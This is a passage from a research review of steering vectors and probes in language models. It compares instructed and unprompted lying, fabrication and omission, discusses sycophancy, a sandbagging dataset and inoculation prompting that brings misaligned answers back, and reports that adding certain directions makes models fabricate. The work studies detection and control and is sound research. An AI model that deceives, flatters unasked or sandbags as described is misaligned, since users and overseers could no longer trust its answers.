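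Luikham also trained probes to separate honest answers, fabrications and omissions. The probe trained on instructed answers correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers in the uninstructed set, but only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions. This could mean that instructed and uninstructed fabrications have different directions, or that the boundary was in the wrong place, since a probe trained on blatant lies may classify milder ones as honest. AUROC doesn't depend on the boundary's position, so it would help distinguish these explanations, at least for fabrications versus honest answers.

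On the response tokens, the instructed and uninstructed directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. These values are close to the 0.5 in the example with a single mechanism and leftovers of equal size. The similarity rose when Luikham removed the direction that separates the instructed setting from the uninstructed one, so some of the original difference came from the setting rather than the deception.

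### Where detection and steering came apart

At the last prompt token, the instructed and uninstructed directions were nearly orthogonal at layer 35, with cosine similarities of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. The uninstructed probe performed barely better than chance there, so the uninstructed direction at this position may well be mostly noise.

Steering results suggest otherwise. Luikham added directions taken from the last prompt token at layers 19 to 32 while the model answered, and scored the answers for fabrication on a scale from 0 to 100.

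| Prompts and steering | No steering | Instructed direction | Uninstructed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to lie, direction added | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Instruction to fabricate, direction subtracted | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instruction to be honest, direction added | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |

Random directions of the same strength left the score in the first row between 3.9 and 7.3. In the second row, subtracting a direction taken from answers given without any instruction to deceive greatly reduced lying under an explicit instruction to lie. If instructed lying used a separate mechanism, this subtraction should have had little effect.

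Subtracting the instructed direction also made 97% of the uninstructed fabrications honest, compared with 86% for the uninstructed direction and 35% for random directions. There were few such fabrications, and the first two percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 cases out of 29.

The uninstructed direction was therefore poor for detection but good for steering. The reverse happened with response tokens. They gave the best probes for uninstructed lies, but subtracting the uninstructed direction from them raised the fabrication score from 6.2 to 20.4. This may be because a probe depends on how much activations naturally vary along a direction, while steering can push them far beyond their normal range. Steering can therefore show that a direction can cause lies without showing that the model uses it when it lies unprompted.

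At the last prompt token, the two directions are almost at right angles in layer 35. Steering with either direction produces lies, but the steering vectors came from layers 19 to 32, where the directions may be more alike. These results would be a strong argument for two mechanisms if they came from the same layers.

### Truthfulness as the default

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements as true or false. In one prompt they told the model it was honest and should judge "correctly", in another that it was dishonest and should judge "incorrectly", and in a neutral prompt they said neither. They took the activations from the last token before the answer.

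The team used sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. For each prompt, they averaged the features over all the statements, then compared the averages. On Llama, the truthful and neutral averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. The deceptive average moved away from both, most sharply between layers 10 and 16 of 32. On Gemma, the gap peaked at layer 21, about halfway through the model.

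The amount of changed text can't explain this pattern. The truthful prompt has seven words that the neutral one lacks. The truthful and deceptive prompts differ in only three words and an article, yet their activations are further apart. A similarity of 0.95 is unremarkable by itself, because every average includes the same statements and most of the same template, but the contrast with the deceptive prompt is informative.

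One reading is that an instruction to be truthful engages whatever the model already does by default. This is good evidence for a shared mechanism for honesty, but the models were already answering truthfully, so the instruction had little to change. On simple affirmative statements, Llama was right 97.3% of the time under the neutral prompt and 97.1% under the truthful one. An instruction to flatter might likewise change a blunt model much more than one that already flatters everyone.

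The deceptive prompt changed both the instruction and Llama's behaviour, lowering its accuracy to 10.3%, so the shift in the middle layers could represent either. Mistral-7B, which Long and colleagues tested only for behaviour, would make a useful control because it was still right on 92.2% of the simple statements under the deceptive prompt, compared with 96.0% under the neutral one. If its activations shifted as much as Llama's, the shift would reflect the instruction more than lying. The analysis of activations covers only Llama and Gemma, and it includes no lies that the models told without being instructed to.

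### One mechanism or two?

The best argument for two mechanisms is that instructed and unprompted behaviour start differently. A model told to lie can take the goal directly from the prompt, whereas a model that lies unprompted to protect a factory has to work out that a lie would help and then choose to tell one. Because these computations differ, a lack of overlap at the end of the prompt is expected and need not be an artefact. For values, each vector still had some effect after everything it shared with the other was removed, and most of the difference in the vectors' vocabulary remained when the value's name was avoided.

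The strongest argument for a single mechanism is that instructed and unprompted behaviour start differently but lead to the same later process. That would explain why Luikham's directions differ before the answer but overlap during it, and why each direction can suppress the other kind of lie. The remaining differences would come from the instruction, the incentive and the choice of questions. This explanation seems more likely for deception on present evidence, though that evidence comes from one model. The results for values also fit if the common direction that prompting adds is something like readiness to comply.

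A detector that reads response tokens only needs instructed and unprompted lies to share the later process. A monitor that predicts a lie before the model answers also needs them to start the same way, so training it on instructed lies would be risky.

A better test would use the same questions for both kinds of behaviour, chosen so that the model sometimes flatters without being asked. Researchers could collect flattering and plain answers under the default prompt and under several flattery instructions, then replay all of them under the default prompt. They could compare the cosine between the unprompted and instructed directions with the cosine between directions computed from two halves of the same data. If the first cosine were clearly lower, even after matching the answers for style and probability, leftover context would be a much less plausible explanation for the difference.

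Researchers would also need to intervene on the activations, because matched answers could still share features of flattering text. If both kinds of flattery depend on the direction found for uninstructed flattery, removing it should stop instructed flattery while leaving the model able to follow unrelated instructions. If uninstructed flattery stopped but instructed flattery continued, that would be direct evidence that the model can produce flattery by a second route.

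## Which prompt and which tokens give a vector that changes behaviour?

When the aim is steering, it may do no harm if the vector partly represents the instruction, so researchers can judge a method by how often adding the vector produces the behaviour and what else it changes. A direction computed from carefully matched answers might represent only flattery and still have little effect when added to the model's activations.

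### Six sources for one vector

Ye and colleagues varied the text and tokens used to compute a steering vector while keeping the steering procedure the same. They tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20 targets in four families. Eleven targets were ordinary things to mention, such as dogs or coffee, and seven were moods or styles, including flattery and heavy use of emoji. The last two were refusing every question and giving nonsensical answers.

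Each vector came from 16 source prompts. The source text was an instruction with a question, the instruction and question with an answer that obeyed the instruction, or the answer alone. Activations were either taken at the last token of each text or averaged over all its tokens. The vector was then added while the model answered unrelated questions, such as "What supports creativity?" A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable, so "cat cat cat" failed.

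| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Based on these averages, a flattery vector would change behaviour most if it came from a request to flatter that the model has not yet answered, and least if it came from a collection of flattering answers.

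The table leaves out two of the collection methods from earlier sections, so it doesn't rank them all. One is replaying a flattering answer under the default prompt, which keeps the question. The table's answer-alone condition drops both the question and the instruction. The other missing method is the persona recipe's response mean, which excludes the prompt tokens that the table includes in its average for instruction, question and answer.

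The scores also average over five ways of turning activations into a vector (four on Qwen), and the ranking depends on which one a researcher uses. The paper gives the breakdown for Gemma:

| Source on Gemma | Average of positive examples only | Difference of means | Difference of means, moods and styles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, last token | 0.206 | 0.767 | 0.934 |
| Instruction, question and answer, average | 0.361 | 0.786 | 0.969 |
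| Answer alone, average | 0.277 | 0.324 | 0.670 |

The two best sources score about the same with a difference of means. Without subtraction, the source that scores best overall has the lowest score of all six. Answers alone do much better for moods and styles than for nonsense, where they score 0.014. Leaving out the question may matter more for nonsense, since whether an answer is wrong often depends on what the user asked.

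Ye and colleagues note that *Persona Vectors*, which studied a small set of character traits, reached a different conclusion about source text. The choice of targets may explain part of the disagreement, because source text matters less for the moods and styles, which are the targets most like those traits.

Each score is the best over a grid of source layers, steering layers and strengths, so it overstates what someone would get with settings fixed in advance. To check whether picking the best settings produced the ranking, the team chose settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. The last-token vector from the instruction and question still beat the averaged vector from the answer alone by 0.198 on Llama, 0.287 on Qwen and 0.281 on Gemma.

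The size of the gap depends more on the judge. The first judge agreed with independent labels on 87% of 400 sampled outputs. When a second judge model, Gemma-3-27B, rescored the outputs, the averages for these two sources rose to 0.84 and 0.63, and the ratio between them fell from 2.4 to 1.3.

### Before the behaviour or after it?

Ye and colleagues explain their results by when each activation occurs. Suppose the answer so far is "Your poem is a" and the model is about to write "triumph". They call the activation at "a" an execution-boundary state because it comes just before the behaviour, while the activation at "triumph" comes after the behaviour has appeared. On their account, the activation at "a" is the better source because it reflects what the model is about to do. An average over a whole answer can still work, because once the model has started to gush, its activations also reflect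 the praise it is about to write.

They tested this with prompts that stop just before the target. For dogs, one such prompt ends with the assistant's unfinished sentence "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Before that sentence, they put an instruction to answer about dogs, three complete example answers about dogs, or both. Averaged over the three models, vectors from the last token succeeded 48% of the time with the instruction, 21% with the examples and 55% with both.

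The 21% result fits the timing account poorly, because that activation also comes just before the target, yet it did hardly better than finished answers with no prompt, at 20%. Reading the activation at the end of a finished answer, with the instruction in the context, gave only 25%. On these figures, a good vector needed both an instruction and an activation read before the behaviour. Ye and colleagues suggest that the examples alone may not reliably prepare the model to produce the target. The examples did better under the second judge, scoring 0.78, compared with 0.90 for the instruction and 0.63 for the answer-alone average.

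Flattery continues through an answer, so "before" and "after" overlap. To separate them, the team used 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving the opposite of a word. Once the model has answered "small" to "big", the task is complete. The "before" prompts ended just before the answer and again had an instruction, three examples or both. The "after" text contained only "big" and "small", and the team averaged the activations over all its tokens. A program, not a judge model, checked the answers against the correct ones.

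All three "before" sources steered far better than the "after" source. Examples worked well here without an instruction, so this is better evidence that timing matters than the dog prompts are. But the "after" text lacked both the instruction and the examples, and its activations were averaged over tokens instead of read at a single token. Reading the activation at "small" after the same full prompt would change only the timing.

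The third test removed part of the vectors built from answers. If $v$ is such a vector and $u$ is a direction from the states just before the behaviour, the team computed

$$v' = v - \frac{v^{\top}u}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}}\,u,$$

which leaves $v'$ at right angles to $u$. For the vectors averaged over instruction, question and answer, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma, from 0.231 to 0.149 on Llama and from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen. The vectors from answers alone lost less in absolute terms, but they still lost 26% to 36% of their success, compared with 35% to 41% for the first group.

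These drops show that the two kinds of vector share something useful, but not that the shared part represents preparation. Both $u$ and $v$ for the dog target presumably contain something about dogs, and removing that would make the model mention dogs less. Well over half of the success also remained in every case.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of prompt on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. They found no clear advantage to reading the activation at the answer token or before it. Some prompts included the answer, and the team read the activation there. Others stopped before the answer and used an instruction, five examples or both to call for one answer or the other. All seven kinds steered about equally well on average, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about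 a third of individual test questions.

Vectors made from the same data with different prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, since with 200 or more examples, vectors computed repeatedly with one kind of prompt had similarities above 0.99. Very different vectors can evidently have the same effect. The study covers one older model, Llama2-7B-Chat, and measures the probability of a single answer token, so it may miss differences that appear in longer answers.

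*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* gives separate evidence that the last prompt token is informative. The study used Qwen2.5 models trained on bad advice with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This method, inoculation prompting, is meant to tie the harmful behaviour to the prompt so that it doesn't appear elsewhere. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the malicious one.

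The team then tried many other system prompts and compared the last-token activation under each with the average from training. The closer the two were, the more often the harmful behaviour returned. The rank correlation was 0.89 on the 7B model and 0.77 on the 14B model. Text similarity between the prompts correlated less strongly with the behaviour's return, at 0.67 and 0.51.

The contrast was sharper for a second behaviour, writing in capital letters. Activation similarity gave 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity gave −0.24 and −0.19. The activation before the answer therefore reflects more than the wording of the prompt. But this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that adding a vector from this position would restore the behaviour.

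### Subtracting the same ending without its context

An activation just before the behaviour also reflects the question, the chat format and the opening words of the answer. Ye and colleagues remove these with tail subtraction. For flattery, the full prompt could contain an instruction to flatter, three flattering exchanges, a question about a new poem and the opening "Your poem is a". The tail is only the last question and the opening. The researcher runs the model on both texts and subtracts the activations at the final "a":

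$$\tilde s_i = h(\ell;\, C_i, e_i) - h(\ell;\, e_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is the ending, $C_i$ is the context before it, and both activations come from the ending's last token. The steering vector is the average of $\tilde s_i$ over the source prompts.

The full activation and the activation for its tail have much in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 on Qwen, 0.77 on Gemma and 0.55 on Llama. Squaring these values suggests that about 68%, 60% and 31% of the full activation's squared length lies along the activation for the tail. Adding the plain average of full activations would therefore mostly add the question and the chat format.

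| Model | Average of positive examples | Minus contrasting examples | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

The middle column is an ordinary difference of means. Its contrasting prompts have the same structure but their own neutral instructions, examples and openings, so the endings don't match exactly. Averaging over 16 prompts reduces random differences between endings only to about a quarter, and doesn't reduce consistent ones. Tail subtraction instead cancels the text of the ending within each pair.

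Tail subtraction also makes the choice of formula matter less. On positive examples alone, replacing the average with the first principal component raised Gemma's score from 0.288 to 0.613. After tail subtraction, the two methods scored 0.862 and 0.863. These are again the best scores over the grid, and the check on held-out questions covered the choice of source but not tail subtraction.

The subtraction compares the same text under two prompts, so it keeps the prompt part of the two-by-two split and removes the text part. The vector still contains the effects of the instruction's meaning, its wording, its mere presence and the examples. Someone trying to separate flattery from the request for it would want to remove most of these effects.

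An earlier method also subtracted activations without an instruction from activations with one. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus an instruction to answer in valid JSON. They took the difference in activations at the last input token and averaged it over many requests. In that example the instruction comes at the end, so the two requests end with different words. Tail subtraction avoids this mismatch.

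The researchers tested the vectors on four models with instructions about format and language. With no instruction in the text, the models complied by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. Putting the instruction in the text, without steering, gave between 60% and 90%. Steering did little for an instruction to finish with an exact sentence, which differed from case to case. The researchers think this is because an average over many such cases can't specify any one of the sentences.

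### How a prompt's effect differs from a constant vector

Stolfo and colleagues added a vector along one direction at every token, adjusting its size to reach a fixed level along that direction. Most steering methods add the same vector at the same strength throughout. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked whether prompts act in this way. They took an answer written under an instruction and recorded it with and without that instruction in the context. In the notation used for the two-by-two table, the effect at each token is

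$$\Delta_t = h(\ell, t;\, P_F, y_{\le t}) - h(\ell, t;\, P_0, y_{\le t}).$$

This difference varied a lot from token to token. For sycophancy, it was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic or not, and close to zero at many other tokens.

Averaging over the response can give the wrong strength when the instruction's effect varies between tokens. Suppose the effect is 5 at each of ten tokens in a 100-token answer and 0.2 at each of the other 90 (the numbers are invented). If the effects all point in the same direction, the average is 0.68. Adding 0.68 at every token is too weak for the ten tokens with the large effect and more than three times too strong for the rest.

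Heyman and Vandeputte trained a replacement in which the current activation sets the strength:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\, w^{\top}h + b)\,v.$$

Training fitted $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the steered activations matched those under the prompt. The examples were all answers that showed the trait. The table gives trait scores averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with the steering strength set so that answers were as coherent as those from prompting.

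| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, strength varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
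| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The first row uses the code from *Persona Vectors*. Varying the steering strength helps considerably at a single layer. Steering at all layers helps more, and keeping the strength constant then works about as well as varying it, possibly because later layers redistribute the effect of constant steering to the tokens where a prompt would have acted.

The activation measurements fit this. Just after the vector was added at one layer, the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were, but in later layers they were closer. So a vector can work without closely reproducing the prompt's effect on the activations at the layer where it is added.

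They also compared five instructions that all asked for sycophancy in different words. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the best imitation came closer to the target prompt's activations than the equivalent prompts did. Much of a prompt's effect on the activations therefore comes from its wording.

One direction per layer was not enough for every instruction. On format instructions for Gemma-2-9B, prompting reached 85.7% and the best steering method reached 71.9%. Some of those instructions contain details, such as a number of sections, that a fixed vector can't specify. According to the summary for *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions but not yet whole system prompts.

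A different approach is to steer only briefly. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start from an attention head's weighted average, with values $u_j$ and weights $a_j$. Adding a prompt token $p$ adds one more term to the average. Changing an existing token $n$ can have the same effect if its new weight and value are

$$a_n' = a_n + a_p, \qquad u_n' = \frac{a_n u_n + a_p u_p}{a_n + a_p}.$$

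The changed token then has the same effect as both together. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable change exists if one can alter how much attention a token receives without altering the information it contributes.

The proof covers one head, with the rest of the context held fixed. A change that matches the prompt exactly for one later token may match only approximately for another, and longer prompts generally make the match less accurate. Still, in tests across four models and five tasks, steering only at the final prompt token often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. These results concern where to add a vector, and the best position to read one from could be different.

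### Why no single choice of tokens is always best

The last token does not always give the best vector. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging over all tokens gave better vectors for steering a model's language. The paper's explanation is that information about the language is spread over the whole text, while the last token may be punctuation. Davarmanesh and colleagues found large differences even between neighbouring template tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, Han and colleagues got most of the effect of a value vector from the first five response tokens.

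A vector's effect also depends on the kind of text it comes from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* builds persona vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories. On the model Apertus-8B, vectors from different kinds of text had cosine similarities below 0.5. For each kind of test prompt, the most effective vector came from the same kind of text. Dialogue vectors scored 18.6 on dialogue prompts but 5.3 on story prompts. The standard deviations were between 17 and 32, so small differences between the averages are weak evidence. Still, it seems sensible to take a vector from text that resembles the setting where it will be used.

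Probe results can depend just as heavily on the tokens. In an informal experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the experimenter trained deception probes on role-played dialogues and tested them on 912 existing responses from a sandbagging dataset. They also replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
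| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same replacement raised one score and lowered the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), and it stayed nearly the same after the experimenter corrected a formatting error in the training dialogues. The cause is unclear, because the fixed sentence removed the reasoning as well as the format, and each choice of tokens had its own trained probe. But testing only one choice of tokens would have led to the wrong general conclusion about the effect of the format.

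### Is the instruction a fault when the aim is control?

A vector meant to make a model behave in a certain way can contain the instruction's meaning without being faulty. Tail subtraction, which keeps that meaning, beat ordinary contrast on all three models. Heyman and Vandeputte trained their best vectors to copy a prompt's effect.

A vector built from an instruction may promote something the instruction mentions, even if the instruction forbids it. Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from instructions not to use a certain word and found that the vectors raised that word's probability. They fixed this by building vectors from instructions to include the word and subtracting them. Similarly, a vector built from "do not flatter" might be worse at making a model blunt than one built from "be blunt", or than subtracting a flattery vector.

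A vector can also promote topics associated with the target behaviour that the user didn't ask for. "Islam" and "Pakistan" were among the words that Stolfo and colleagues' vector for answering in Urdu promoted most. The success rate for the target behaviour doesn't measure this, so the test also needs questions where such associations would be out of place, such as a request for a recipe in Urdu.

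Writing an instruction in the prompt takes less work than making a vector for it, and is the better choice for many format instructions. But a vector's strength can be adjusted, and a vector can also reinforce a prompt. When Stolfo and colleagues increased the strength of a vector for brevity, a film plot shrank from 324 words to 81 and then to 23. On Phi-3-mini, Heyman and Vandeputte raised accuracy on format instructions from 72.5% with the prompt alone to 89.8% by adding a single-layer vector, while the coherence score fell from 84.6 to 82.2.

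Suppressing behaviour that nobody requested is harder. If a vector represented only the request for flattery, subtracting it would have no effect on a model that flatters unasked. This problem doesn't always arise, since the direction from Luikham's instructed lies stopped nearly all of the uninstructed ones. But Ye and colleagues scored their vectors on producing behaviour, not on removing it, so the best source in their comparison may not be the best one for suppression. A direct test would use poems that the model overpraises under the default prompt, subtract vectors obtained from several sources, and check whether the praise becomes more accurate or the model becomes negative about good poems too.
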